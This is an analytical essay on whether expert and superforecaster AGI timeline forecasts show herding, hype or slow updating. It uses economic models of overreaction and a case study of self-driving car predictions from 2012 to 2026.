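Superforecasters and experts appear to have nearly closed the gap between their AGI forecasts since the tournament, from 14 years to three. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP medians of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, from a survey in April and May 2026. The superforecasters now expect AGI earlier than the experts do.

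The definitions are too different for this comparison to show convergence. In the tournament, a system only had to pass four tests. The LEAP definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. LEAP panelists also gave dates on the assumption that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. The experts' median date was four years later in LEAP than in the tournament, even though AI improved a great deal between the two surveys, so the harder definition probably had a large effect.

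A change in the definition of AGI can make forecasts appear to converge, as the tournament's participants show. In the tournament, those who also completed a survey in the following months gave median probabilities of 21% (superforecasters) and 45.5% (experts) that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In the later survey, their medians for AGI by 2070 were 13% and 25%, so the gap between the groups fell from 24.5 points to 12.

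But both groups gave the lower probability to the later year, which makes sense only if the second definition was much harder to meet. It required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally large economic change. Gaps in percentage points tend to shrink as probabilities approach zero. The experts' odds were about 3.1 times the superforecasters' in the tournament and 2.2 times in the survey. The expert samples also differed, with at most 14 people answering the Bostrom question and 59 the later one.

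LEAP offers a better comparison because it asked one question twice, nine months apart. Panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The table shows the average expected level among panelists who answered both times.

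| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. If experts and superforecasters had been copying each other, the experts should have moved down toward the superforecasters, but both groups moved up. The averages could mean that superforecasters learned more from the year's AI news or that they deferred to the experts, whose first answers the institute published in November 2025.

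Individual answers changed less consistently. Among the experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Shared news should have moved most forecasters in the same direction. Herding would produce changes in both directions if high estimates came down and low ones went up, but so would random noise in the first answers.

More experts came to favour the same answer, with the share who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rising from 38% to 53%. But the average probability that experts gave to level 8 rose only from 31% to 35%. A shift of one or two percentage points can change which outcome an expert thinks most likely, so the growing agreement is weak evidence that their forecasts converged.

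### Agreement without copying and copying without agreement

People agree more easily where there is plenty of public evidence. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. In spring 2026, LEAP panelists forecast the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The groups disagreed much more about when AI would reach eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037.

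Panelists did not need to copy each other to reach the first set of answers, because the record stood at about 1.5 hours when the survey opened and they had to project it only eight months ahead. If they had simply been following the crowd, their forecasts for the eight-hour date should have been close together too.

Karger and Kuusela (2026) found a similar contrast in forecasts of AI's economic effects. Experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about the pace of AI progress. Benchmarks provide evidence about the pace, but there is little evidence yet about an economy with highly capable AI. The pattern fits the idea that shared evidence produces agreement, although a comparison across questions can't show whether experts' views converged over time.

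Herding can also leave the overall spread wide if optimists and sceptics each copy others in their own camp, making each camp more uniform while the two stay far apart. Adamczewski found two clusters in the 2023 survey. For 2080 and 2100, many researchers' fitted forecasts gave the automation of every occupation a probability near zero, and many others gave it a probability near one. The clusters could reflect copying within camps, different readings of the question, or real disagreement about how hard the last few jobs will be to automate. To look for copying, an analyst would need to follow the same people over time and measure the spread within each camp, keeping everyone in the camp where they started. If the analyst sorted people afresh each time, anyone who changed sides would count as a member of the other camp, and both camps could look uniform throughout.

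## Hype: overshoot followed by reversal

Hype pushes forecasts past where the evidence points before they come back, whereas slow updating leaves them short of it. People also use the word "hype" for any forecast they find too optimistic, but nobody can check whether they are right until the outcome is known. Researchers can look for hype earlier by looking for the reversal.

Write F for a forecast and R for the forecast that the evidence supported at the time. Any revision then has two parts:

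change in F = change in R + change in (F − R)

The first part is a response to news, and the second is a change in how far the forecast is from what the evidence supports. In hype, forecasts overshoot R and then return to it without enough bad news to explain the reversal.

Suppose the evidence justifies moving a forecast date for AGI from 2050 to 2046. If forecasters move to 2040 and then return to 2046 without new evidence, they overreacted at first. But a reversal can also be a reasonable response to news, as when forecasters move to 2046 and then return to 2050 because a famous result turned out to be wrong. Some reversals may have both causes. If dates move six years later and disappointing news justified two of those years, hype can explain at most the other four.

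### Diagnostic expectations

Honest people can overshoot because of how memory works. In diagnostic expectations, the model that Bordalo and colleagues use to explain overreaction, the outcomes whose probability rose most come to mind most easily, so people give them too much weight:

distorted probability ∝ new probability × (new probability ÷ old probability)^θ

The number θ measures the distortion, and a forecaster with a θ of zero is rational. Suppose that θ is 0.5 and that news should raise the probability of AGI by a given year from 20% to 40%. The probability of AGI doubles, so the forecaster multiplies 40% by √2. The probability of no AGI falls from 80% to 60%, so she multiplies 60% by √0.75. After rescaling the results to add up to 100%, she gives AGI a 52% chance, which is a move in the right direction but 12 percentage points too far.

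For a forecast of a number, such as a date, the model reduces to a simple rule if beliefs follow bell curves:

F_t = R_t + θ(R_t − R_{t−1})

The bracket contains the latest news. Bordalo and colleagues estimated θ in three ways for their 22 economic series and found an average of about 0.5, so forecasters reacted to news about 50% more than they should have.

With this θ, news worth 4 years moves a forecast by 6 years. In the next period that news is no longer new, the extra term disappears, and the forecast moves 2 years back. It needs no bad news to do so. If u_t is the change in the rational forecast, the revision is

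r_t = (1 + θ)u_t − θu_{t−1}

and neighbouring revisions have a correlation of

−θ(1 + θ) ÷ [(1 + θ)² + θ²]

which is −0.3 when θ is 0.5. The slope of the error-on-revision regression is also −0.3. Revisions further apart have no correlation at all, so diagnostic expectations produce a quick overshoot and a quick correction, but no long drift.

The correction can take longer if people compare the present with a more distant past. Bordalo and colleagues cite earlier work on forecasts for listed American companies, where the model fitted best when "news" meant everything learned in the previous three years. Suppose AGI forecasters also react to three years of news, and the evidence warrants moving their dates 4 years earlier in each of three years and then stops changing. By the third year, they have moved their dates 18 years earlier, when the evidence warranted 12. They then move them 2 years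 later in each of the next three years, although there has been no bad news. The three moves to earlier dates were still responses to separate pieces of good news, so if news is unpredictable, one year's revision doesn't help predict the next, even with the longer memory.

The same distortion makes forecasters overreact to bad news about AI progress. If the news warrants delaying their AGI dates by 4 years, they will delay them by 6 and then reverse part of the change, so a sudden shift to later dates could itself be an overshoot.

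### How slow news and trend-following produce drift

Share prices show a similar combination. Prices that have risen tend to keep rising for three to twelve months, but shares that did worst over five years tend to do well over the next five. *A Unified Theory of Underreaction, Momentum Trading and Overreaction in Asset Markets* (Hong and Stein, 1999) showed how a single piece of news that spreads slowly can produce both patterns.

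Their market has two groups of traders. "Newswatchers" study the company but ignore its share price. "Momentum traders" look only at recent price changes. When newswatchers trade alone, the price moves gradually to its proper level as the news reaches more of them, without overshooting. Momentum traders notice the rise and buy, which speeds it up. The first to buy make money. But the rise they cause looks just like the effect of good news, so it attracts more momentum traders, and the last of them buy above the proper price.

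Forecasters could do the same. Suppose some news warrants AGI dates 12 years earlier, and another quarter of forecasters learn of it each year. This alone would move the consensus 3 years earlier in each of four years. Now add people who see dates falling and push the consensus beyond where the news alone would put it, by half of the previous year's move. Over the four years, the total shift toward earlier dates reaches 3.0, 7.5, 11.3 and 13.9 years. It then shrinks to 13.3 and 11.7 over the next two years and settles at 12 after some smaller swings.

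This correction could in principle improve on a lagging consensus, but it overshoots when many people publish forecasts corrected this way. Each follower sees a real pattern but can't tell how much of the latest move came from news and how much came from other followers. Hong and Stein write that underreaction "sows the seeds for overreaction".

The traders in Hong and Stein's model have money at stake, which most forecasters don't, and Hong and Stein admit that their assumptions have less support from experimental psychology than those of rival theories. But a drift followed by an overshoot can arise without trend-followers if people learn slowly and expect changes to last longer than they do.

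Suppose a breakthrough adds 10 points a year to the pace of AI progress on some index. This boost fades by a fifth each year, but forecasters think it fades by only a tenth. Because their evidence is noisy, they move their estimate only 40% of the way from what they had expected to each new reading. The table shows the average forecast, in which the noise cancels out.

| Years after the breakthrough | Actual boost | Boost forecast a year earlier | Forecast error |
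|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 3.6 | +4.4 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 4.8 | +1.6 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.9 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 4.5 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.3 | −0.7 |

At first the forecasters expect too little because they haven't yet recognised the size of the boost. By the fourth year they have recognised it, but they expect too much because they wrongly believe it will last. Economists call this delayed overshooting. Regressing consensus forecast errors on forecast revisions across many such episodes would give a slope of about +1.2, which looks like plain underreaction. The slope is positive because the largest revisions come early, while forecasts are still too low. A positive slope is therefore no evidence against later overshooting.

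The further ahead these forecasters look, the more they overstate how much of a known boost will remain. They overstate it by an eighth after one year (0.9 instead of 0.8) and by a factor of more than three after ten years (0.35 instead of 0.11). Forecasts of distant events like AGI are therefore more exposed to this kind of hype than forecasts of next year's benchmark scores. Bordalo and colleagues review research that fits this pattern, in which analysts overreact when forecasting companies' long-term earnings growth but underreact when forecasting one year ahead.

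### Delayed overshooting in economic forecasts

Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, looked for this pattern in forecasts of US unemployment and inflation from 1968 to 2017. To identify when news arrived, they used two series of economic shocks from earlier research, estimated with a statistical model of ten or more economic variables. One series tracks the kind of shock that explains the most variation in unemployment over the business cycle, and the other is the equivalent for inflation. They then traced the outcome and the median forecast for 20 quarters after each kind of shock.

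A typical unemployment shock raised unemployment by roughly 0.4 percentage points at its peak, about three quarters later, and the effect had almost disappeared after twelve quarters. In the quarter of the shock, forecasters predicted roughly half of the rise, but they later kept expecting high unemployment after it had returned to normal. Their errors changed sign after about 4.1 quarters for unemployment and 6.4 for inflation. A second method gave 4.9 and 7.8 quarters. The later errors were smaller than the early ones but lasted longer.

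Forecasters underreacted for less time than these figures suggest. They were forecasting three quarters ahead, so when the shock hit they had already made their forecasts for the first three quarters and could not have allowed for it. They underreacted in unemployment forecasts made up to about one quarter after the shock, and in inflation forecasts made up to three or four quarters after it.

Angeletos and colleagues prove that in their model, errors change from positive to negative only if people expect changes to last too long and also learn slowly enough. If they learn quickly, they overshoot from the start. If they expect changes to fade too soon, they never overshoot. In a presentation of the work, Angeletos and colleagues also list the overweighting of representative outcomes, the idea behind diagnostic expectations, among the explanations that fail to produce a delayed overshoot.

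The pattern also appeared in data from 1984 onwards, in a second survey of professionals, and after technology, oil-price and investment shocks. The evidence is stronger for unemployment than for inflation, where overshooting was only weak when shocks were identified in a simpler way. The charts use 68% confidence bands, which are about half as wide as the usual 95% bands. An earlier study by Coibion and Gorodnichenko measured how quickly errors shrink after a shock. It could not have found overshooting because its method forced the errors to keep the same sign.

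Underreaction and hype can therefore look the same until the reversal. Suppose the consensus date for AGI moves from 2060 to 2057, 2054.9 and 2053.4 in successive years, like the slow forecaster's dates in Section 2. If the news warranted 2050, forecasters are still catching up. If it warranted 2056, they overshot in the second year and have moved further from the right date since. Only independent evidence about which date the news warranted can distinguish the two explanations before the forecasts reverse.

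### Very large surprises

Forecasters may underreact to ordinary news and overreact to extraordinary news about the same thing. Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar (2022), in *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes*, examined 63,601 consensus forecasts of sales growth for companies in many countries, comparing each forecast's error with analysts' revision over the previous year. Among small and moderate revisions, larger upward revisions went with sales growth further above the forecast, which indicates underreaction. The relation reversed among extreme revisions, where analysts tended to have raised or cut their forecasts too far.

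Their explanation is that sales growth has a lasting part, which changes moderately, and a temporary part, which occasionally changes by a huge amount, so a huge surprise is probably temporary. Suppose 50% of a 10-point surprise in growth lasts into the next year, but only 10% of a 50-point surprise does. The right forecast is 5 extra points in both cases. An analyst who expects 30% of any surprise to last underreacts to the ordinary surprise, forecasting 3 extra points, and overreacts to the huge one, forecasting 15.

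This need not contradict the experiments of Augenblick and colleagues, in which people underreacted to strong signals. Those experiments measured a signal's strength by how much it should change people's minds, and a large surprise doesn't always justify a large change. For example, a company's sales may grow by 50 percentage points more than expected because it bought a competitor, which may reveal little about next year.

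In AI, the risk of overshooting is greatest when a spectacular result comes from something that can't be repeated, such as a one-off increase in spending. The capability usually remains, but the pace of improvement may not last, so a forecaster who projects a record year into the future can overshoot even though every result was real. Epoch AI considered this kind of one-off jump when it examined the arrival of reasoning models. If the source of a large gain can be repeated, expecting the faster pace to fade would also be a mistake. The sales data show how analysts handled temporary shocks, but an AGI forecaster first has to decide whether a shock is temporary.

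### The Gartner hype cycle

The best-known picture of hype is the hype cycle, a curve that the technology consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. After a new technology appears, the curve rises steeply to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climbs a gentler "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) presented it as a way to help companies separate hype from reality and decide when to adopt a technology. Gartner still offers the method to clients as a view of how a technology will evolve.

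There is little evidence for Gartner's hype cycle curve. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies in its reports. They still thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, though not necessarily with Gartner's model.

*The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023), a later review, found little academic research on hype cycles beyond attempts to confirm that they exist. It also notes that the vertical axis of the hype cycle can stand for either expectations or visibility. Researchers usually measure visibility, using news coverage, internet searches or patents. But journalists may stop writing about a technology because it is no longer new, even if everyone who follows it is as optimistic as before. A fall in coverage is therefore weak evidence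 that anyone's forecast has reversed.

In the review, Alkemade and Suurs came closer to measuring expectations. They analysed several thousand events in the Dutch biofuels industry between 2000 and 2008, such as public statements of what people expected from the technology. They found signs of a hype cycle in all three biofuel technologies they studied. This shows that the pattern can occur, but three related technologies in one country are too small a sample to estimate how common it is.

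Even if the hype cycle were reliable, it would not identify hype in AGI forecasts. The curve does not show what level of expectations the evidence supports, so a fall could mean that enthusiasm faded or that the technology disappointed. The curve also has no dates. Someone who places AGI at the peak predicts that expectations will fall and later recover, but unless they also predict when and by how much, almost anything that happens later will fit the prediction.

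### Public enthusiasm and private belief

Some people benefit from sounding more optimistic than they are. A founder who predicts an early date for AGI may find it easier to attract investors and staff, and will probably have raised the money long before anyone can check the prediction.

Exaggeration produces an overshoot and reversal only when it grows and then shrinks. If a founder always names a date five years earlier than the one she believes, her public dates misstate her beliefs but move exactly as her beliefs do. Suppose instead that she expects AGI in 2040 throughout, but says 2038 in an ordinary year, 2034 while raising money, and 2038 again afterwards. Her public date moves four years earlier and then back, although her belief never changed.

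Incentives can also push public forecasts later. A researcher who fears ridicule may give a later date than she believes, then move it earlier once early dates become respectable. Her public forecasts drift earlier for years without news to explain the change, but there is no overshoot to correct.

Comparing named with anonymous forecasts can help show whether forecasters overreact to attract public attention. Bordalo and colleagues used one survey that publishes its forecasters' names and one that keeps them anonymous. Individuals overreacted in both, so a desire for attention can't be the whole explanation. Forecasters who gained by erring in one direction should also be wrong in that direction on average, but in most of the series the average error was close to zero.

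This is only limited reassurance about AGI, because economists forecast events a few quarters away, and a habit of exaggerating would soon show in their records. A better test would compare anonymous forecasts from people at AI companies with the same people's public statements before and after funding rounds. Comparing founders with outsiders would not be enough, because people who sincerely expect AGI soon are more likely to start companies to build it.

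Enthusiasm can also change when AGI arrives. Shi and Herniman describe research in which shared expectations motivated people and helped them coordinate their work on a new technology. If excitement about AGI brings in money that speeds up research, a rational forecaster should move her date earlier. That part of the shift is a justified update rather than hype, even though hype may have started it.

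### Telling a hype reversal from a response to bad news

When forecast AGI dates move later, an analyst first has to subtract the shift caused by time passing. If a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in every remaining year, their forecast moves one year later with each uneventful year.

The rest of the move should follow identifiable bad news that was large enough to explain it. The two-trend forecaster from Section 3 gives a rough sense of how large is enough. She thought AGI was 4 years away on the fast trend and 7.5 on the slow one. If disappointing results cut her probability of the fast trend from 80% to 50%, her mean date should move about one year later. If her published date moves five years later, about four of those years are unexplained.

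A new model can be better than the last and still be bad news. If forecasters expected a large improvement and got a small one, they should move their AGI dates later. An analyst therefore has to compare results with what forecasters expected. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores are useful for this because they resolve soon. If AI meets or beats those forecasts and AGI dates still move later, the case for hype is stronger.

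| Evidence | Response to bad news | Reversal of hype |
|---|---|---|
| Results before the reversal | Worse than forecasters expected | As good as expected, or better |
| Size of the move | About what the news warrants | Larger than any bad news warrants |
| Who moves | Cautious and enthusiastic forecasters alike | Mostly those who moved furthest on the way up |
| Many similar cases | An earlier rise doesn't predict a fall | Rises tend to come before falls |

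Each comparison can mislead. Slow forecasters may react this year to bad news from last year, so a month without major news before the reversal doesn't prove hype. Random errors can also make the most enthusiastic forecasters move back furthest, just as they can create false signs of herding. And forecasters may overreact to real bad news, making the reversal too large even though their earlier enthusiasm may have been justified.

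The clearest evidence would come from asking forecasters in advance how far particular results would move their dates. A forecaster who adds two years to her date after a weak model release is responding to news if she had said beforehand that such a release would add two years. If she had said it would make no difference, the change needs another explanation.

The outcome of a single forecast doesn't show whether forecasters overshot, because they can be right after going beyond their evidence or wrong after following it carefully. Showing that they tend to overshoot takes many cases. If the correlation between neighbouring revisions is −0.3, an analyst would need about 43 independent revisions to distinguish it from zero at the usual 5% level. The AGI record is much too short for that, which is one reason to compare it with technologies such as self-driving cars, where many of the forecast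 dates have already passed.

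## Self-driving car forecasts from 2012 to 2022

In September 2012 California's governor signed a law allowing tests of driverless cars on public roads. At the signing, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said people could "count on one hand" the years until the public could use such cars. *Google's Sergey Brin* (woofclan, 2012) reports this as a promise of such cars within five years, and *Jerry Brown Signs Driverless Car Bill* (Consumer Watchdog) reports it as a forecast that the technology would be widely available. Brin also said driverless cars would be commercially available within a decade.

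The Metaculus question *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed* gives October 2020 as the date when cars that need no driver within a limited area became commercially available. Measured against that date, rides for ordinary people came three years later than Brin forecast and commercial availability came two years earlier, so the accuracy of his forecast depends on the exact claim as much as on the year.

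It also matters whether the car still needs a driver. SAE International, an engineering society, grades automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a person has to watch the road. At level 4 it drives itself without human backup in certain places and conditions, and at level 5 it does so everywhere. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ford autonomous cars could be available to the public. Eventually* puts Ford's planned driverless car at level 4 and Tesla's Autopilot at level 2. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted in October 2014 that the next year's cars could drive 90% of their miles on Autopilot. Tesla released Autopilot for highways a year later, but it was driver assistance, so its release is little evidence that Musk could forecast driverless cars.

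### What the companies promised

A company's target date for self-driving cars is partly a forecast and partly a plan. It is also a way to reassure investors that the company isn't falling behind its rivals. In August 2016, Ford promised a ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals within five years (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). A month later, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, wrote that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years (International Business Times UK, *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*). General Motors (GM), which owned the self-driving company Cruise, was aiming for 2019.

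| Date made | Who | Claim | Date predicted | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Brin, Google | Ordinary people can use driverless cars | 2017 | 5 |
| October 2014 | Musk, Tesla | A passenger can sleep until the car arrives | 2023 | 9 |
| December 2015 | Musk, Tesla | "Complete autonomy" | 2017 | 2 |
| August 2016 | Ford | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheels or pedals | 2021 | 5 |
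| September 2016 | Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides are in autonomous cars | 2021 | 5 |
| May 2017 | Musk, Tesla | A driver can sleep at the wheel | 2019 | 2 |
| January 2018 | GM | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheels or pedals | 2019 | 1–2 |
| April 2019 | Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | 1 |
| April 2022 | Musk, Tesla | Cars drive at least as well as people | 2022 | Under 1 |

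Forecast timelines shortened fastest in 2014 and 2015, when Musk brought his date for full autonomy forward by six years in fourteen months. In 2016, several companies settled on 2021 as their forecast date.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. GM missed its 2019 launch, and in 2020 Ford delayed its launch by a year, citing the pandemic. Argo AI closed in October 2022. It had been developing Ford's self-driving system with money from Ford and Volkswagen.

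### What independent forecasters expected

People with no product to launch mostly gave later dates. Steven Underwood of the University of Michigan interviewed 20 experts around 2014. According to WardsAuto (2014), they thought fully autonomous urban cars could appear in 2025, though some said 2019 and others about 2030. WardsAuto also reports that Underwood told an industry audience that 2020 was "the date for introduction of all these systems", a statement that left out both the 2025 date and the range of answers.

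In *Self driving car bets* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains why he bet at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets because almost everyone he spoke to disagreed with him.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks was more cautious. In January 2018 he published dated predictions, which he has scored every year since, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Most give the earliest year in which he thought something might happen, so they are not directly comparable with median dates.

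| Date made | Who | Claim | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2014 | Underwood's 20 experts | Fully autonomous urban cars | About 2025 |
| Early 2016 | Metaculus users | Fully autonomous cars by 2018 | 35% |
| April 2016 | Christiano | Driverless ride-hailing in ten US cities by July 2023 | 60% |
| January 2018 | Brooks | Driverless taxis in ten major US cities, using cars that people also drive | Not before 2025 |
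| January 2018 | Brooks | Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major US city | Not before 2032 |

The Metaculus forecast of a 35% chance of full autonomy by 2018 comes from zavaindar (2015), in *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?*, a question that resolved No. The forecast looks high because the earliest votes among Underwood's experts were for 2019, though the No resolution alone doesn't make it wrong.

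In 2013 Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, told a London audience that robotaxis would arrive there on 22 June 2026. As that day approached, three companies were waiting for regulators to let them start. Templeton admits in *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026) that the exact day was a joke, but the year reflected what he really expected. With so many forecasts on record, a few were bound to be this close.

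### Whether bad news explains the reversal

A hype reversal happens without enough bad news to explain it. Self-driving cars had plenty of bad news, but the Tempe death was weaker evidence about the technology than its publicity suggested. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *What happened to self driving cars* (2021) noted that human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, and thought that all the self-driving companies combined had driven less than that. If they had driven 20 million miles by then, human drivers would have had an 18% chance of at least one fatal accident over the same distance. One death therefore couldn't show that the cars were much more dangerous than human drivers, although it made regulators and the public more wary.

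The missed launches were stronger evidence because they contradicted the companies' own forecasts. Anyone who had believed Ford and GM had good reason to push back their expected dates. But many people in the industry had never believed them. Christiano says almost everyone he asked thought a 50% chance of ten cities by 2023 was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. Lyft's forecast required a much larger service two years earlier, so anyone who doubted Christiano's claim should have doubted Lyft's even more.

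Other industry polls were also cautious. Greentech Media's *Not So Fast. Fully Autonomous Vehicles Are More Than a Decade Away* describes an informal poll of 300 automotive, energy and technology executives at a conference. Nearly 75% said American consumers would not be able to buy a level 5 car before 2030. Level 5 is harder than what Ford had promised, so an executive could accept Ford's date and still give this answer. Just Auto reports a J.D. Power survey in which industry experts thought robotaxis wouldn't be ready for widespread public use until 2025.

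Public announcements were therefore more optimistic than people who knew the technology. Christiano disputes that there was wild overoptimism at all. He says the evidence for it consists of company valuations, vague headlines and Musk's statements. High valuations are weak evidence, because an investor who gives a company a 10% chance of success can sensibly back it if success would return more than ten times the investment.

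Some of the optimism was sincere, though. The economist John Quiggin had made an optimistic forecast, and in *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (2021) he explains what misled him. After cars drove themselves successfully in desert trials, he concluded that the main problem was solved, when engineers had solved only the easiest part. He also admits to wishful thinking, since he never liked driving and was approaching the age when a self-driving car would be most useful.

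Part of the reversal would have happened without bad news, because the deadline was getting closer. Christiano lowered his probability of a ten-city service by July 2023 from 60% in April 2016 to 50–60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. If he had assumed the same chance of arrival in every year that the service had not yet arrived, his initial 60% would imply about 12% a year. With no news at all, his probability would then have fallen to 53% by mid-2017 and below 50% early in 2018, much as it did. But a ten-city service takes years to build, so nobody should have expected it in 2016 or 2017, and two years without it should have lowered his probability by less than this. Some of the fall was probably a response to disappointing progress.

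*When will most cars drive fully automatically?* reports on repeated surveys of the public. Between 2014 and 2016, 15–22% of respondents expected most cars in their country to drive themselves by 2020. By 2018 only 3–5% did, but 2020 was then only two years away. Among people who answered more than one survey, 39.4% moved their forecast to a later year and 35.3% to an earlier one. This is a slight overall shift toward caution, far smaller than the collapse in expectations that would follow a wave of enthusiasm.

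### Repeating the same number of years ahead

Musk's forecasts of full autonomy went from nine years ahead to two or three, then to one. This differs from saying "five years away" every year, which shows that a forecaster is not learning from the years that pass. Every year from 2019 to 2023, Musk said full autonomy would come within the year.

Musk's five forecasts are strong evidence of overconfidence. If each had a 50% chance of coming true when he made it, the chance that all five would fail was (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32. This calculation doesn't require the forecasts to be independent, because Musk made each one after the previous year's had failed. He was far more confident than 50%, and in 2019 he said he was certain. The evidence is a little weaker than the calculation suggests, because people remember Musk's forecasts for having failed.

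The same reasoning doesn't work for Brooks's list of 20 predictions by executives. Eighteen had come due by January 2026, and he counts none as fulfilled. But most of the executives made their predictions before the others had failed, and all the predictions depended on the same technology, so they would all be wrong if it was harder to develop than expected.

Repeating a forecast is much easier to defend when its horizon is longer. The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed industry experts every two years. *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* reports that in 2021 most of them expected level 4 uses to emerge by 2024 or 2025. In the 2023 survey, the expected dates had slipped by two to three years on average, according to *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*. By 2025 they had slipped by another one to two years, and *Where to next?* puts the large-scale rollout of robotaxis worldwide at 2030.

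Between 2021 and 2025, the experts' dates moved three to five years later, so they still expected full deployment to be about as far away as before. That can be rational, since forecasts should move up to about a year later with each uneventful year. Between 2021 and 2023, the dates slipped by as much as the passage of time required or slightly more, and between 2023 and 2025 by as much or slightly less. The experts seem to have responded to some bad news around the time Argo AI closed, and then to neutral or mildly good news.

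### Why so many people said 2021

BMW, Ford and Lyft all named 2021 as the year for self-driving cars, as Motor Authority's *Private car ownership a thing of the past by 2025* noted when Lyft published its forecast. *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021) reports that the US Transportation Secretary, Anthony Foxx, also said fully autonomous cars would be everywhere by 2021. Underwood's 20 experts, by contrast, gave dates up to 11 years apart.

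The companies may have copied one another, since a car maker that announced 2024 would have looked three years behind Ford. But all these forecasts date from 2016, so companies that independently predicted "five years" would also have arrived at 2021. Brin had also predicted about five years in 2012, which gave a date of 2017.

Later statements can help separate the two explanations, because a company that copied a date would keep it, while one that favoured a certain number of years would give a later date each time. Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, kept to 2021 when he repeated the promise in January 2017, although Lui (2017), in *Ford Wants Its Own Fully Self-Driving Car by 2021*, still described the car as five years away. Ford was therefore committed to its date, and GM then chose 2019 instead of copying it, but this doesn't show how the companies first arrived at 2021. An analyst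 would need internal documents from before the announcements, or forecasts from engineers who hadn't seen other companies' dates.

Christiano's bets show the opposite of herding. Although he knew that most informed people disagreed with him, he gave their opinion little weight. He now thinks he should have given it more. In his view, a 30–40% chance would have been reasonable in 2016, and 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

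### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, now runs a large driverless taxi service. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that it operated in 15 markets by December 2026. Its paid rides had grown from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo's figures show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. Tesla's service is much smaller, with about 3.3 million driverless miles by October, but in November it was running cars without safety drivers in eight cities in Texas and Florida.

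The technology did arrive, but later than several of the forecasts had predicted. Brooks counted five US cities with Waymo service in January 2026, and Compton (2026) reported 14 by September in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. The tenth city therefore came about three years after Christiano's deadline.

| Claim | Date predicted | When it happened | Actual wait ÷ predicted wait |
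|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people can use driverless cars (Brin) | 2017 | October 2020 | 1.6 |
| Driverless ride-hailing in ten US cities (Christiano) | July 2023 | Between January and September 2026 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Paid rides in cars without steering wheels or pedals (Ford) | 2021 | By September 2026, from Tesla | 2.0 |
| Most Lyft rides are in autonomous cars (Zimmer) | 2021 | Not yet | More than 2 |

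Anyone who took Argo AI's closure as proof that self-driving cars were only hype would have been proved wrong within about three years by another company's success. That success doesn't excuse Ford, which had promised to mass-produce the cars itself, or show that 2021 was a sensible target date in 2016.

Some sceptics now look too pessimistic. In late 2023 a Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Cruise stopped operating, and GM closed the service a year later. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be near. The number of Waymo rides has since grown tenfold. Brooks says that by the start of 2025 Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like the one he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest. In January 2026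 he wrote that Tesla was not on the way to a real service, but its small driverless operations later that year make that doubtful too.

Brooks doesn't concede the 2032 prediction, because remote staff still help Waymo's cars when the software is uncertain. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for help with dark traffic lights that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked intersections. His prediction was about eight years too late if "driverless" means only that there is no driver in the car, but it still stands if the word also rules out remote human help.

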